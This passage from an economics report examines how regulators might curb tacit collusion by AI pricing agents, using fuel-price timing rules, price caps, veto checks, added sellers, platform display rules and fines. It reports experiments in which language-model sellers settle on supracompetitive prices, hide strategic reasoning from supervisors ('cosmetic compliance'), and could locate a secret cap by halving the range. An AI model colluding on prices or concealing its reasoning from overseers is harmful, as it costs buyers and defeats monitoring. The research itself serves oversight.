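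Every German station came under the rule on the same day, so the study has no untreated group. The rule also began on the Wednesday before Easter. Paha and Siebert (2026) found that petrol cost nearly 3 cents more on Thursday than on Wednesday, and that the price had risen by a similar amount again by Saturday. Jung and colleagues control for holidays, but that correction can't be very reliable with only one Easter in a four-week window. Margins stayed up after the holiday, so Easter is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

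Prices were steadier under the rule. Gregor (2026), in *High Noon*, counted about 20 price changes per station on the last day before it took effect and about six on the first day with it. The one permitted increase was far larger than the many small ones it replaced, and prices fell more slowly afterwards. heise's *ADAC*, which reports figures from the German motoring association of that name, puts the average noon increase for petrol at just over 9 cents. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation also found that prices were steadier but probably no lower. By September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had abolishing the rule on its agenda, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) noted that the hoped-for fall in prices had not come.

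### Why a limit on increases can raise prices

Denter's explanation considers a single station with no rivals, which faces either low or high demand in each half of the day. The station may cut its price in the second half but not raise it. Even if demand is low in the first half, the station has a reason to set a high price then, in case demand rises later. Under some conditions this raises the average price.

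But those conditions are extreme. In the model, the average price rises only when the station's preferred price for busy periods exceeds what any buyer would pay in a quiet one, so the station sells nothing in the first half of the day. In every other case, the average price stays the same and buyers are better off because the station cannot fully exploit the busy period. Real petrol stations do not stand empty from noon until the evening rush, so the German increase probably has another cause, or at least can't be explained without adding competition between stations to the model.

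Coordination is a more plausible explanation. Under a limit on increases, rivals can respond to a price cut at once, but a station that cut its price by mistake can't raise it again until the next day. The limit also removes the hardest step in an Edgeworth cycle, deciding who raises the price first, because every station knows that the others are about to raise their prices at noon. Gregor too warns that the rule could make it easier for stations to align prices without an agreement.

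By this reasoning, a rule meant to encourage undercutting would have to slow rivals' response to a price cut. But that means forbidding some sellers from lowering their prices for a while, and few politicians would want to defend such a rule for petrol.

Even a simple timing rule needs enforcement. Funk's *Gegen 12-Uhr Regel verstoßen* (2026) and tuenews (2026) together report the first penalties for stations that broke the German rule and a maximum fine of 100,000 euros. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* adds that the federal cartel office had recorded many deviations. A firm could build the timing into the software that carries out its pricing agent's decisions, so that the model could not break the rule.

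### Would a lock affect language models?

No published experiment appears to have tested language-model sellers under a price lock, a limit on price increases or unequal repricing speeds. Their behavior without such rules suggests that the results would vary by model.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put models from four families into the same markets. Gemini changed its price in about half of the first 30 periods and then stopped responding to its rivals. Claude also followed rivals' price cuts for about 30 periods and then stopped. DeepSeek still changed its price in 27 percent of later periods. GPT never stopped responding, and when a rival undercut it late in a run, it usually matched the new price instead of going lower.

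A price lock would hardly affect Gemini or Claude once they have stopped changing their prices, but before that it could slow the fall in prices. Claude opened at 2.50 and DeepSeek at 2.74 on average, both far above the monopoly price, and competition in the early periods brought prices down. If each price had to stand for ten periods, the sellers could change their prices only three times in the first 30 periods after their opening move. A limit on price increases alone would not slow the fall. A lock would interfere most with GPT's habit of matching prices, because matching deters undercutting only if it comes quickly.

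A first experiment could compare markets with no price lock to markets where all sellers have the same lock. In one version of the lock, sellers would reprice at the same time, and in the other they would take turns. Researchers would need to lengthen the runs in proportion to the lock, since a seller with a ten-period lock makes only 30 pricing decisions in 300 periods. Otherwise they could mistake slower learning for a change in the prices the agents eventually settle on.

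### Logging, revision and veto

A check inside the pricing loop uses separate software to compare each price the agent proposes with a cap before buyers see it. The software may only log the proposal, ask the agent to reconsider, or refuse to post the price. Unlike a compliance instruction, this veto doesn't rely on the model to comply.

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Anto and Vazquez compared these three modes in a two-seller market. The revision mode gave the agent one chance to change its price.

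| Model | Result | How the agent's notes treat the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought it to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market itself |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision pushed it past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Above the competitive level in every mode | As a wall to stay just under |

Anto and Vazquez report an effect of −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision on their index of supracompetitive pricing. The order of the modes reverses from one model to another, so these figures don't show that a veto is the better choice for a regulator.

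GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the rule by pricing just under the cap, but its price was still above the competitive level. The cap must therefore have been too high to produce competitive prices, and an agent that took it literally had no reason to go lower. Claude Sonnet 4's result is in a way less reassuring. The cap cannot have forced its price all the way down, so the rest of the drop must have come from how the model interpreted the veto, and a new version might interpret it differently. DeepSeek's overshoot resembles the near-cost prices that GPT-5-mini charged when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude.

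Anto and Vazquez also asked whether a supervisor could tell which interpretation an agent had formed. They compared the agent's private notes, its public justification for its price, and a structured flag in which it reported on its own conduct. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic reasoning that was in the notes, which they call cosmetic compliance. In other cases, the strategy did not appear even in the notes. The flag was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable. Prices are a better guide because they show whether an agent is staying just under the cap.

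A veto rule also needs to specify which price applies after a rejection. If the software replaces a rejected price with the cap, the agent loses nothing by proposing too much, and the veto becomes an ordinary price cap. Reposting the last approved price avoids that, but it also blocks a justified increase after costs have risen. Keeping the cap secret would not help for long. An agent that knows only that the cap lies between the competitive and monopoly prices can find it to within a cent in about six proposals by halving the range each time.

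### Choosing a cap without knowing demand

In a real market, a regulator can't calculate the competitive price from a formula. The simplest substitute is the price before sellers adopted pricing agents, adjusted for costs, which works if the market was competitive then. A fixed percentage over cost is easy to administer but ignores how readily buyers switch between sellers, and easy switching can more than halve the competitive markup.

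A better method uses the seller's own sales. A seller that maximises its current profit, taking its rivals' prices as given, charges

$$p = c + \frac{q}{|\Delta q / \Delta p|},$$

where $c$ is its unit cost, $q$ its sales, and the denominator is the number of sales it loses per unit of price increase when rivals stay put. Suppose both sellers in the standard test market charge 1.70. Each sells 43.5 units and would lose about one unit for every 0.01 added to its price, so the formula justifies a margin of 0.44. Their actual margin is 0.70. If the regulator lowers the cap and repeats the calculation at the new prices, the cap approaches 1.473, and nobody has to know the whole demand formula.

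The regulator has to know how sales respond to price, and that takes experiments. If the 100 potential buyers decide independently, measuring the response with a typical error of 10 percent would take about 100 periods of switching one seller's price back and forth between 1.65 and 1.75. The rival must also hold its price during the test. If it follows the seller's price changes, the seller loses fewer customers when it raises its price, and the regulator will set the cap too high. The cap also depends on costs, which the firm usually reports itself, and every cent it adds to its reported cost raises the cap by a cent.

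Austria avoided part of this problem with its fuel "price brake" in 2026. The government cut existing retail margins by a set amount rather than setting the price of fuel. RegFollower reports that this amount was reduced from 5 cents a litre to 2.5 in mid-May, and that sellers could comply on average where prices fluctuated. Dawn's *Austrian government shrinks inflation-fighting petrol price 'brake'* (2026) reported that the margin cut would end on 1 June. In Germany, two states proposed a flexible cap on fuel prices, but in July the Bundesrat (2026) declined to support it.

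Lawyers have long used such difficulties as a reason to leave tacit collusion alone. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, describes the standard objection that having judges regulate prices does more harm than good. Sethi thinks pricing algorithms help courts overcome this objection, but this is only partly true of language models. A court can rerun the agent under a proposed cap, which it could never do with a human manager, but it still needs a competitive price to compare the result with. The rerun would also have to include the agent's full set-up, because the results of Bichler and colleagues depended on how they deployed a model.

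A loose cap can still help because it prevents the worst pricing mistakes. For the GPT-5-mini sellers that charged 2.312, a cap at the monopoly price would have raised profits by about 40 percent and nearly tripled what buyers gained from the market.

### When the cap becomes the price

A published price cap can help sellers keep prices high without talking, because it gives them all the same number to settle on, which economists call a focal price. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found evidence of this in the US credit card market of the early 1980s, where states capped interest rates. Many banks charged exactly the maximum even where, by Knittel and Stango's estimates, competition would have led to a lower rate. Dirk Engelmann and Wieland Müller later did not find the effect in laboratory markets designed to bring it out.

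Language models may be more susceptible than the people in those laboratory experiments. Most of Tran and Yu's trained models set their first price at the "reference price" mentioned in the prompt. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, one kind of agent periodically reset its price to the ceiling, and rivals learned to price profitably just below it. They did so even when they could not see its price and had to rely on their own sales.

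A price cap above the competitive price also reduces sellers' incentive to undercut each other. The table shows two sellers who both charge the cap in the standard test market.

| Cap | Price index | Profit per seller | Extra profit from the best price cut | Patience needed to hold the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.00 | 33.75 | 7.45 | 0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0.72 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 0.26 |
| 1.70 | 0.50 | 30.4 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
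| 1.60 | 0.28 | 27.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1.50 | 0.06 | 23.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A tighter cap reduces overcharging but makes the rest harder for competition to remove. Under a cap of 1.60, a seller can raise its profit by only about 2 percent by undercutting, and an agent that explores little will probably never find that gain.

Whether the cap helps then depends on what the agents would charge without it. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 in the test by Fish and colleagues, with a median of 1.72. If a cap of 1.60 had held every run at that price, buyers would have recovered well over half of their loss. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.554 in the market of Riemer and colleagues, so the same cap would be above the average price there and could lead those agents to charge more.

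Prices within a cent or two of the cap are the first sign that sellers may be coordinating on it, particularly when their costs differ. Bunching alone proves little, because a cap below the competitive price also causes it. The two cases can be told apart by checking whether each seller would earn more by raising its price, which suggests the cap is too low, or by cutting it, which suggests coordination. But when the cap is near the competitive price, the gain from cutting may be too small to measure.

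A regulator can learn more from how prices respond when costs or the cap change. If costs fall and prices stay at the cap, competition is not pushing prices down. The regulator could also raise the cap slightly in a few randomly chosen markets. Prices that competition was already holding below the old cap should stay where they are. If they rise to the new cap, the agents are using the cap to set their prices.

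## Adding sellers, mixing algorithms and directing buyers to cheaper offers

Authorities and online marketplaces can also change the competition the agent faces without changing the agent. They can bring in more sellers, encourage rivals to use different pricing tools, or show buyers the cheapest offer first.

### More sellers

Economists expect collusion to get harder as the number of sellers grows, because each colluding seller gets a smaller share of the profit and a seller that cheats can take customers from more rivals. In the standard test market, sellers need a patience (discount factor) of at least 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price when there are two of them, 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five.

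Keppo and colleagues ran markets of two to five sellers, all using the 32B model with a patience of 0.95. They compared every price with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The table adds the benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price | Reported excess over 1.47 | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Corrected excess | Price index | Rounds to converge |
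|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 | never |

The price was about the same percentage above the competitive level with four sellers as with two. The five-seller figure is still too low after the correction, because those runs never converged and Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest of the five final prices.

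The rise at three sellers has two likely causes. One is that the monopoly price goes up, because a third product appeals to some people who would otherwise buy nothing. At a price of 1.925, 27 of the 100 potential buyers buy nothing when there are two sellers, but only 20 when there are three. The higher monopoly price accounts for less than half of the increase. The other cause may be that 2.00 is a round number and therefore easy for sellers to settle on without communicating. Tran and Yu's trained models also settled on 2.00 in a market with two sellers, where it isn't the monopoly price. Buyers were worse off with the third seller despite the extra choice. By the consumer-surplus formula, they gained about 42 per period from two sellers at 1.801, 35 from three at 2.00 and 73 from four at 1.632.

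Collusion probably weakened with four and five sellers because the agents had trouble finding a common price. With three sellers, they wrote confidently about matching each other at 2.00, but with five they wrote about the danger of being undercut. Theory doesn't explain the weakening, since a patience of 0.95 is more than enough to sustain collusion in every row. But the convergence test also gets stricter as sellers are added, because every pair of prices has to stay within 5 percent for 100 rounds, and five sellers make ten pairs.

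Other models were better at keeping profits high with four sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four copies of Claude reached a profit gain of 0.79 and four copies of Gemini reached 0.72. Bichler and colleagues tested three and four identical agents in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, the competitive price is about 0.11 and the ceiling is 0.36. Three agents ended at an average price of 0.26 and four at the ceiling, though each result comes from a single run. Entry is still worth encouraging, but a regulator can't assume that a fourth or fifth seller will end collusion.

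### A third seller that prices at random

Garra added a different kind of third seller to the market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. This seller drew a random price each period between 1.428 and 1.518, a narrow band around the old competitive price, regardless of what the others did. Garra puts the two agents' competitive price against such a rival at 1.389 and the price that maximises their joint profit at 1.563.

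The agents' prices ended below the new competitive price in all 14 runs. The price index was −0.367 under P1, the wording that stresses protecting profitability, and −0.571 under P2, which mentions that undercutting sells more. These values look more extreme than they are because the distance between the benchmarks shrank from 0.452 to 0.174. The agents' prices were 0.06 below the competitive price under P1 and 0.10 below it under P2.

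Any third seller at that price would have lowered prices somewhat, whether or not the agents had been colluding. One way to estimate this effect is to assume that the agents kept the same price index and only the benchmarks moved.

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price without the entrant | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Price if only the benchmarks had moved | 1.488 | 1.360 |
| Price with the entrant | 1.325 | 1.290 |

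On this estimate, ordinary competition accounts for 0.24 of the 0.41 drop under P1. The other 0.16 could come from disrupted collusion. But P2 prices also fell by 0.07 more than the benchmarks imply, and the P2 agents had not been overcharging, so something other than disrupted collusion must have lowered their prices. The P2 agents may have treated the entrant's low draws as undercutting and cut their own prices in response.

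The agents' notes do suggest some disruption, because they mention price wars about 11 times per run, compared with about 38 without the entrant. An entrant with a fixed price of 1.47 would help separate the two effects, because it would add the same competition without the random movement.

In Keppo and colleagues' study, the third seller was also a language model, and it matched the others' price of 2.00. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a new seller helps most when it won't follow the others to higher prices.

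Garra doesn't report whether the entrant could have covered its costs. The entrant would have earned about 10 per period under P1 before fixed costs, according to the demand formula. Choosing its price carefully would have added less than 1 to that. It could have survived unaided if its fixed costs were below about 10 per period.

With higher fixed costs, the entrant would have needed a subsidy. It raised the combined gains of buyers and sellers by about 16 per period compared with the untreated P1 market, so a subsidy makes sense only if the fixed costs are between 10 and 16. About two thirds of that gain comes from having a third product, to which the logit formula assigns a generous value. If the entrant sold a copy of an existing product, the case for subsidizing it would be much weaker. The subsidy might also have to continue indefinitely, since Garra did not test what the agents charge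 after the entrant leaves.

### Pairing different algorithms

Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning seller. They first trained the Q-learning algorithm against another one until its preferred prices stopped changing. They then froze what it had learned in some runs and let it keep learning in others. The lower of the two final prices was 2 percent above the competitive level with the frozen version and 8 percent above it with the learning one. No run converged within 1,000 periods.

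The language model tried to hold a steady price and wrote about encouraging cooperation. The frozen algorithm kept jumping between prices whatever the model did, and the model eventually cut its own price from 1.59 to 1.51. The learning version of the algorithm was even more erratic. It starts by setting every price at random and reduces the random share to about 2 percent by period 1,000. If that schedule restarted when the algorithm was paired with the language model, about a quarter of its prices were random, which few firms would accept from a pricing tool.

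Petrol stations in Germany provide some field evidence on mixed markets. In a 2024 study, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

However, a language model can easily lead some algorithms to higher prices. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a simple rule that raised its price by a step after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. The language model matched the rule's price from period 3, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. They reached the ceiling in period 21 and stayed there. By contrast, an algorithm that used the rival's visible price to calculate what other prices would have earned stayed one or two steps below the language model and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods the language model stopped charging its high price,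 and both fell to about 0.19.

Mixing language models with other algorithms can even hurt buyers when the language models would have competed anyway. Buyers kept 95 percent of the available gains when two of Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents, working from summaries of past results, faced each other. They kept only 72 to 84 percent when one of these agents faced a standard learning algorithm instead. The algorithm was slow to lower its high prices, so the agent could win the sale by charging only slightly less.

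### Differences in patience and size

When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a short-sighted one, the average price was 1.619, or 10 percent above the competitive level. That is close to the midpoint between the prices of two patient agents and two short-sighted ones. Prices rose with the number of patient agents, and pairing different types had little effect in itself.

The extra 10 percent may not be collusion. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The patient agent's price is close to 1.64, which is the best price for a slow seller facing a faster rival, even without any threat of punishment. The short-sighted agent earned within 1 percent of the most it could earn that period. With GPT-5-mini, the same mix of agents still priced above the monopoly level, at 1.999.

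Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give competing firms the same pricing objectives. Given these results, reviewers should also ask which objective the merged firm would adopt, because a merger that made all the firms short-sighted would lower prices in this market. Such a merger would presumably have other disadvantages.

Pairing models of different sizes made almost no difference to the price. A 32B agent and a 14B agent settled at 1.775, 21 percent above the competitive price, compared with 1.801 for two 32B agents, though they took 458 rounds instead of 195. In the run described in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and then began to follow. Once the smaller model had settled near 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75. Under the demand formula, the larger model would then earn 34.3 per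 period and the smaller one 30.0. The two models are closely related, both trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the test provides little evidence about rivals with unrelated software.

### Models from different providers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired models from different providers in their quantity market, and this didn't reduce collusion there either. Without any compliance measures, the three mixed pairings averaged a collusion score of 3.22 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for the three same-model pairings. With 45 runs of each kind, the difference is within the margin of error.

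*Who Leads and Who Collects* provides the most detailed evidence. It tested the cheapest models from four providers in markets with four sellers, with reasoning set to the minimum. In unmixed markets, the average price was 2.29 with Gemini, 1.91 with Claude, 1.51 with DeepSeek and 2.62 with GPT. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the unmixed markets for the same models. Each kind of market had 20 runs.

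| Sellers | Price, mixed | Price, unmixed average | Profit gain, mixed | Profit gain, unmixed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
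| One of each | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The paper concludes from the profit figures that mixing alone does not reduce collusion. Across all runs, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the unmixed average.

Mixing looks better when judged by price, since all seven mixed markets were cheaper than the average of their unmixed counterparts. Prices fell most in markets that included GPT. Four GPT sellers on their own tended to drift far above the monopoly price, and the presence of other models prevented this. Mixing therefore seems to have corrected bad pricing more than it broke up collusion. In a few of the mixtures with GPT, prices fell below cost, which no firm could sustain.

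In markets without GPT, the final price depended on the starting price and on when the models stopped undercutting each other. Gemini always opened at 3.00, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at high prices. DeepSeek undercut more often and for longer. Claude ended at a much lower price when competing with two DeepSeek sellers than when competing with copies of itself.

These results suggest that a rival helps buyers if it keeps undercutting other sellers and doesn't follow their price increases. Using a different brand or size of model, or a different type of algorithm, doesn't guarantee this behavior, so a regulator that wanted to promote useful diversity would have to test particular combinations.

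DeepSeek earned more than the other model in every two-model market, usually by charging slightly less. If firms chose the model that had earned the most against their rivals, they might all move to DeepSeek. The market would then be less diverse but more competitive, since four DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of only 0.24.

### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

An online marketplace decides which offers buyers see, so it can influence competition without choosing the sellers or their software. In a 2023 paper, Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. Under these rules, undercutting becomes more profitable because it brings in buyers who would not otherwise have seen the offer.

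The simplest rule is to show each buyer only the cheapest seller, chosen at random when prices are equal. In the standard test market, two colluding sellers would then charge about 1.80 and earn 27.6 each. Either could almost double its profit for one period by cutting its price by a cent. But the price war afterwards would also be worse for the sellers, because it would drive profits to zero, so the patience needed to collude rises only from 0.39 to 0.50. If the sellers still collude, buyers gain about 29 per period, compared with 33 if they could choose between both products at the monopoly price.

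Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed that exposure rules can work in theory even when sellers are infinitely patient. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, low prices sometimes required rules that considered past prices and treated sellers unequally. These rules made it harder for the algorithms to share the profit from high prices by taking turns making sales.

A made-up rule for the standard test market shows how this can work. The seller on display keeps its place until its rival undercuts it by at least 0.30. It can then charge 1.30 and earn 28.3 per period indefinitely, because the rival would have to sell at cost to replace it. Neither seller will accept less than 28.3 for long, since either could take the display place by undercutting a high price. Together they would need 56.6 per period, but they can earn at most 55.2 under the rule, so no way of sharing the profit satisfies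 both, however patient they are.

At a price of 1.30, buyers gain as much from the one visible seller as they would from two at the ordinary competitive price. But the hidden seller earns nothing and may leave. The remaining seller would then have no reason to keep its price down, so a rule used in practice would have to leave the hidden seller enough business to survive.

Designing such a rule by hand requires guessing how sellers will respond. In 2022, Gianluca Brero, Eric Mibuari, Nicolas Lepore and David Parkes instead used reinforcement learning to find rules for the "buy box", the part of a product page that directs buyers to a chosen seller. The platform's algorithm learned which rules left buyers better off after the sellers' algorithms had adapted to them. The learned rules prevented collusion and still worked when sellers behaved differently or had costs outside the range used in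 training.

### What could change with language models

Both groups of researchers tested their rules on reinforcement-learning sellers. Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products suggests how language models might respond to the simplest rule, showing buyers only the cheapest offer, because the cheapest seller there already gets every buyer. Two agents that saw the full price history still kept prices high and left buyers with only 15 percent of the available gains, so the rule may not be enough for agents of that kind.

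In one run, two language-model agents using GPT-5.6 Terra also took turns restoring a high price and undercutting it. They averaged 0.29 over the last 100 periods, well above the competitive level, and split the profit almost evenly. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's history-based rules target this kind of sharing, so they are the more promising ones to test on language models.

A Q-learning seller discovers the reward for a price cut by trying prices at random. A language model that never tries a lower price would not discover it, but the platform can explain the rule in words. The explanation might make the rule work much faster, but it might also help the agents get around it, for example by tacitly agreeing to take turns being cheaper. An experiment should therefore compare agents that are told the rule with agents that have to infer it from their sales.

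Learning a rule as Brero and colleagues did would require simulating many markets, which is expensive when every price requires a call to a language model. Bichler and colleagues built a simple algorithm that imitates one type of language-model agent, and a platform could train its rule on similar algorithms instead. But theirs imitates agents that price competitively among themselves, and the platform would need one that imitates agents that don't.

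### The platform's own interest

Whether a platform wants low prices depends on how it earns money. If it takes a percentage of sales, its income rises with sellers' total revenue. In the standard test market, revenue per period is 139 at the competitive price of 1.47, 148 at a price of 1.73 and 141 at the monopoly price. This platform would therefore prefer prices more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. It has good reason to stop sellers from charging 2.31, as the GPT-5-mini agents did, but not to bring prices down to 1.47.

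Under the rule with the 0.30 margin, revenue would fall to about 123. The platform would need roughly 15 percent more buyers to earn as much as it did from two sellers at the monopoly price. Low prices could attract those buyers from other marketplaces. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found that exposure rules can benefit the platform as well as buyers. A platform that charges a fixed fee per order has a simpler reason to want low prices, since they lead buyers to order more.

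Platforms also rank products by how well they suit each buyer. Qiu, Huang, Singh and Srinivasan found in 2023 that personalised rankings can lead pricing algorithms to charge more, because a price cut improves a seller's position less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of language-model agents that shop for buyers. Buyers lose without any agreement between the platform and the sellers, so a regulator that relied on the platform to police its sellers would also have to check the platform's rankings.

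## Fines and graduated sanctions tied to market outcomes

Unlike a compliance instruction, a fine makes high prices less profitable, so even an agent designed only to maximize its owner's profit has a reason to charge less. An authority can tie fines to prices, output or market shares without having to prove what an agent intended.

Three studies have fined language models for overpricing or dividing a market. Two used fixed rules to set the fines, and overpricing or market division fell substantially. In the third, another language model chose the fines, and prices hardly changed.

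### How large a fine has to be

Let $r$ be the chance that a colluding seller pays a sanction, $S$ the size of the sanction and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this condition for deterrence:

$$r\,S \geq \Delta\pi.$$

The expected fine and the gain from collusion have to be compared over the same length of time. In the standard test market, each seller gains 11.45 per period by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. Suppose two sellers collude for 300 periods and face a one-in-ten chance of a single fine at the end. To offset the gain, the fine would have to be about 34,000 for each seller, which is more than three times everything the seller earned in those 300 periods and more than most firms could pay.

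Existing cartel fines would often be too small to deter collusion in the test market. US sentencing guidelines set the base fine for price-fixing at 20 percent of the affected sales, which comes to about 14 per period at the monopoly price. That fine would deter collusion on its own only if more than four out of five colluding sellers had to pay it. The European Union caps its fines at 10 percent of a company's annual turnover. For a seller that reprices daily and sells nothing else, the cap is about 2,560, while the gain from a year of collusion is about 4,180. Margins in the test market are unusually high, so the shortfall would be smaller in most industries.

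### Fixed fines and damages that grow with the overcharge

The size of a penalty matters less than how it changes with the price. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) models a cartel that sets its price over time while trying not to arouse suspicion. In the model, the cartel's long-run price is lower when detection is more likely or when courts apply a larger multiple to damages, but the size of a fixed fine does not affect it.

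A fixed fine costs a cartel the same amount at every price level, as long as the chance of detection depends on how the price moves and not on how high it is. The fine therefore doesn't change which price is most profitable. A large fixed fine can still deter firms from forming a cartel, but this effect may be weak for pricing agents that collude tacitly, because they never decide to form one.

Damages work differently because they are the overcharge per unit times the number of units sold. A simplified one-period version shows how they change the best price. Let $b$ be the benchmark price that the court treats as competitive, and $k$ the damage multiple times the chance of paying. Each seller's expected profit is

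$$(p-1)\,q-k\,(p-b)\,q=(1-k)\left(p-\frac{1-kb}{1-k}\right)q.$$

The cartel therefore prices as if its unit cost were $(1-kb)/(1-k)$ instead of 1. With triple damages and a one-in-ten chance of paying them, $k$ is 0.3. If the benchmark is the true competitive price of 1.473, the cartel's best price falls from 1.925 to about 1.87. Doubling the chance of paying lowers the cartel's best price to about 1.77.

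Harrington also finds that the cartel charges more when the court uses a more competitive benchmark, even though that rule looks harsher. In the formula, if the court sets the benchmark at the unit cost of 1, the cartel's effective cost is 1 again, so its best price returns to 1.925. Damages are then a tax on all profit, and the cartel can't reduce the tax rate by charging less.

### A penalty hidden in the profit figures

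Garra adapted this idea for language models. In every period, the simulated regulator calculates the price index $z_t$ from the sellers' average price. It then averages the index over the last 25 periods to get $\bar z_t$ and sets a detection probability of

$$\phi_t=\min\{1,\;0.02+0.8\max(0,\bar z_t-0.2)+0.5\max(0,z_t-z_{t-1})\}.$$

Detection is therefore unlikely until the average index passes 0.2, and a sudden price increase makes it more likely. The probability of detection is zero for the first 24 periods, before the regulator has a full window of data.

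Each seller also accumulates a stock of harm $X$, which decays by 10 percent per period:

$$X_{i,t}=0.9\,X_{i,t-1}+0.15\max(0,\,p_{i,t}-1.473)\,q_{i,t}.$$

The agent's market history shows its ordinary profit minus the expected penalty, $\phi_t X_{i,t}$. Subtracting the expected penalty every period, instead of drawing an occasional large fine at random, makes the results less noisy.

If both sellers hold the monopoly price, each overcharges by 0.452 on 36.5 units, or about 16.5 per period, and the stock of harm levels off at 1.5 times that amount, or 24.7. The detection probability is 0.02 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.66, so the penalty is about 16.3. That leaves each seller a profit of 17.4, well below the 22.3 it would earn by competing.

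The rule is much gentler on moderate overpricing. The table shows what each seller earns if both hold a steady price.

| Price index | Price | Detection probability | Profit before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.473 | 0.02 | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.563 | 0.02 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 25.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.654 | 0.18 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 26.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.744 | 0.34 | 31.5 | 5.9 | 25.7 |
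| 0.8 | 1.835 | 0.50 | 33.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.925 | 0.66 | 33.75 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The most profitable steady price is about 40 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. At that price, sellers earn a fifth more than they would by competing, even after the penalty. Two patient sellers who understood the rule would charge about 1.65.

Under P1, the prompt wording that stresses protecting profitability, the agents' average price index fell from 0.569 without the rule to 0.080 with it. Under P2, which mentions that undercutting sells more, the index was already negative without the rule and rose slightly with it, from −0.166 to −0.091.

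### Why the average price ended so low

The P1 average probably combines very different runs. Three of the seven runs ended above the competitive price, compared with all seven without the rule. At a steady index of 0.08, the penalty would take about 0.2 percent of profit, but Garra reports an average penalty of 4.74 percent over the last 50 periods. Some sellers must have been charging much more than the average suggests.

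If the three high-priced runs paid the whole penalty at steady prices, their index was roughly 0.47. The other four must then have averaged about −0.2, since the average across all seven was 0.08. That would mean agents in three runs overpriced by close to the most profitable amount, while agents in the other four charged too little. The runs may not have split this neatly, but an average of 0.08 is poor evidence that the rule guided agents to the competitive price.

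The penalty also reduced what the agents could gain from high prices. The best shared price earns each seller 11.45 more than competing does without the penalty, but only 4.6 more with it. An agent that explores little could easily miss the smaller gain.

The rule may also have worked partly because the agents misinterpreted its effects. Nobody told them about the penalty, and a keyword search of their notes found no clear sign that they had identified it. One agent recorded a profit of 26.16 from charging 1.70 against a rival at 1.69, and attributed the result to a "severe penalty for being undercut". The demand formula gives a profit of 29.9 at those prices before any penalty, so the regulator's penalty took about 3.7, while being undercut by one cent cost only about 0.5. An agent that makes this mistake will tend to match or undercut its rival too often, which pushes prices down.

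That agent could have discovered the deduction by multiplying its margin by its sales. A more capable model might do this and then look for the most profitable price under the rule, so the penalty could work less well on such models.

With the penalty, the agents kept some habits associated with collusion. Garra estimates that under P1, an agent lowered its next price by about 0.043 after a rival cut its price by 0.10, compared with 0.017 without the penalty. The agents mentioned price wars in their notes about 48 times per run, compared with about 38 in the untreated runs. The P1 notes often described stable coordination around 1.47, which is the competitive price. Agents that think they are coordinating there might gradually raise their prices once the penalty stops, but the experiment didn't test this.

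### Warnings, fines and suspensions in a quantity market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a longer ladder of sanctions in their quantity market, where colluding firms usually divide the two products between them.

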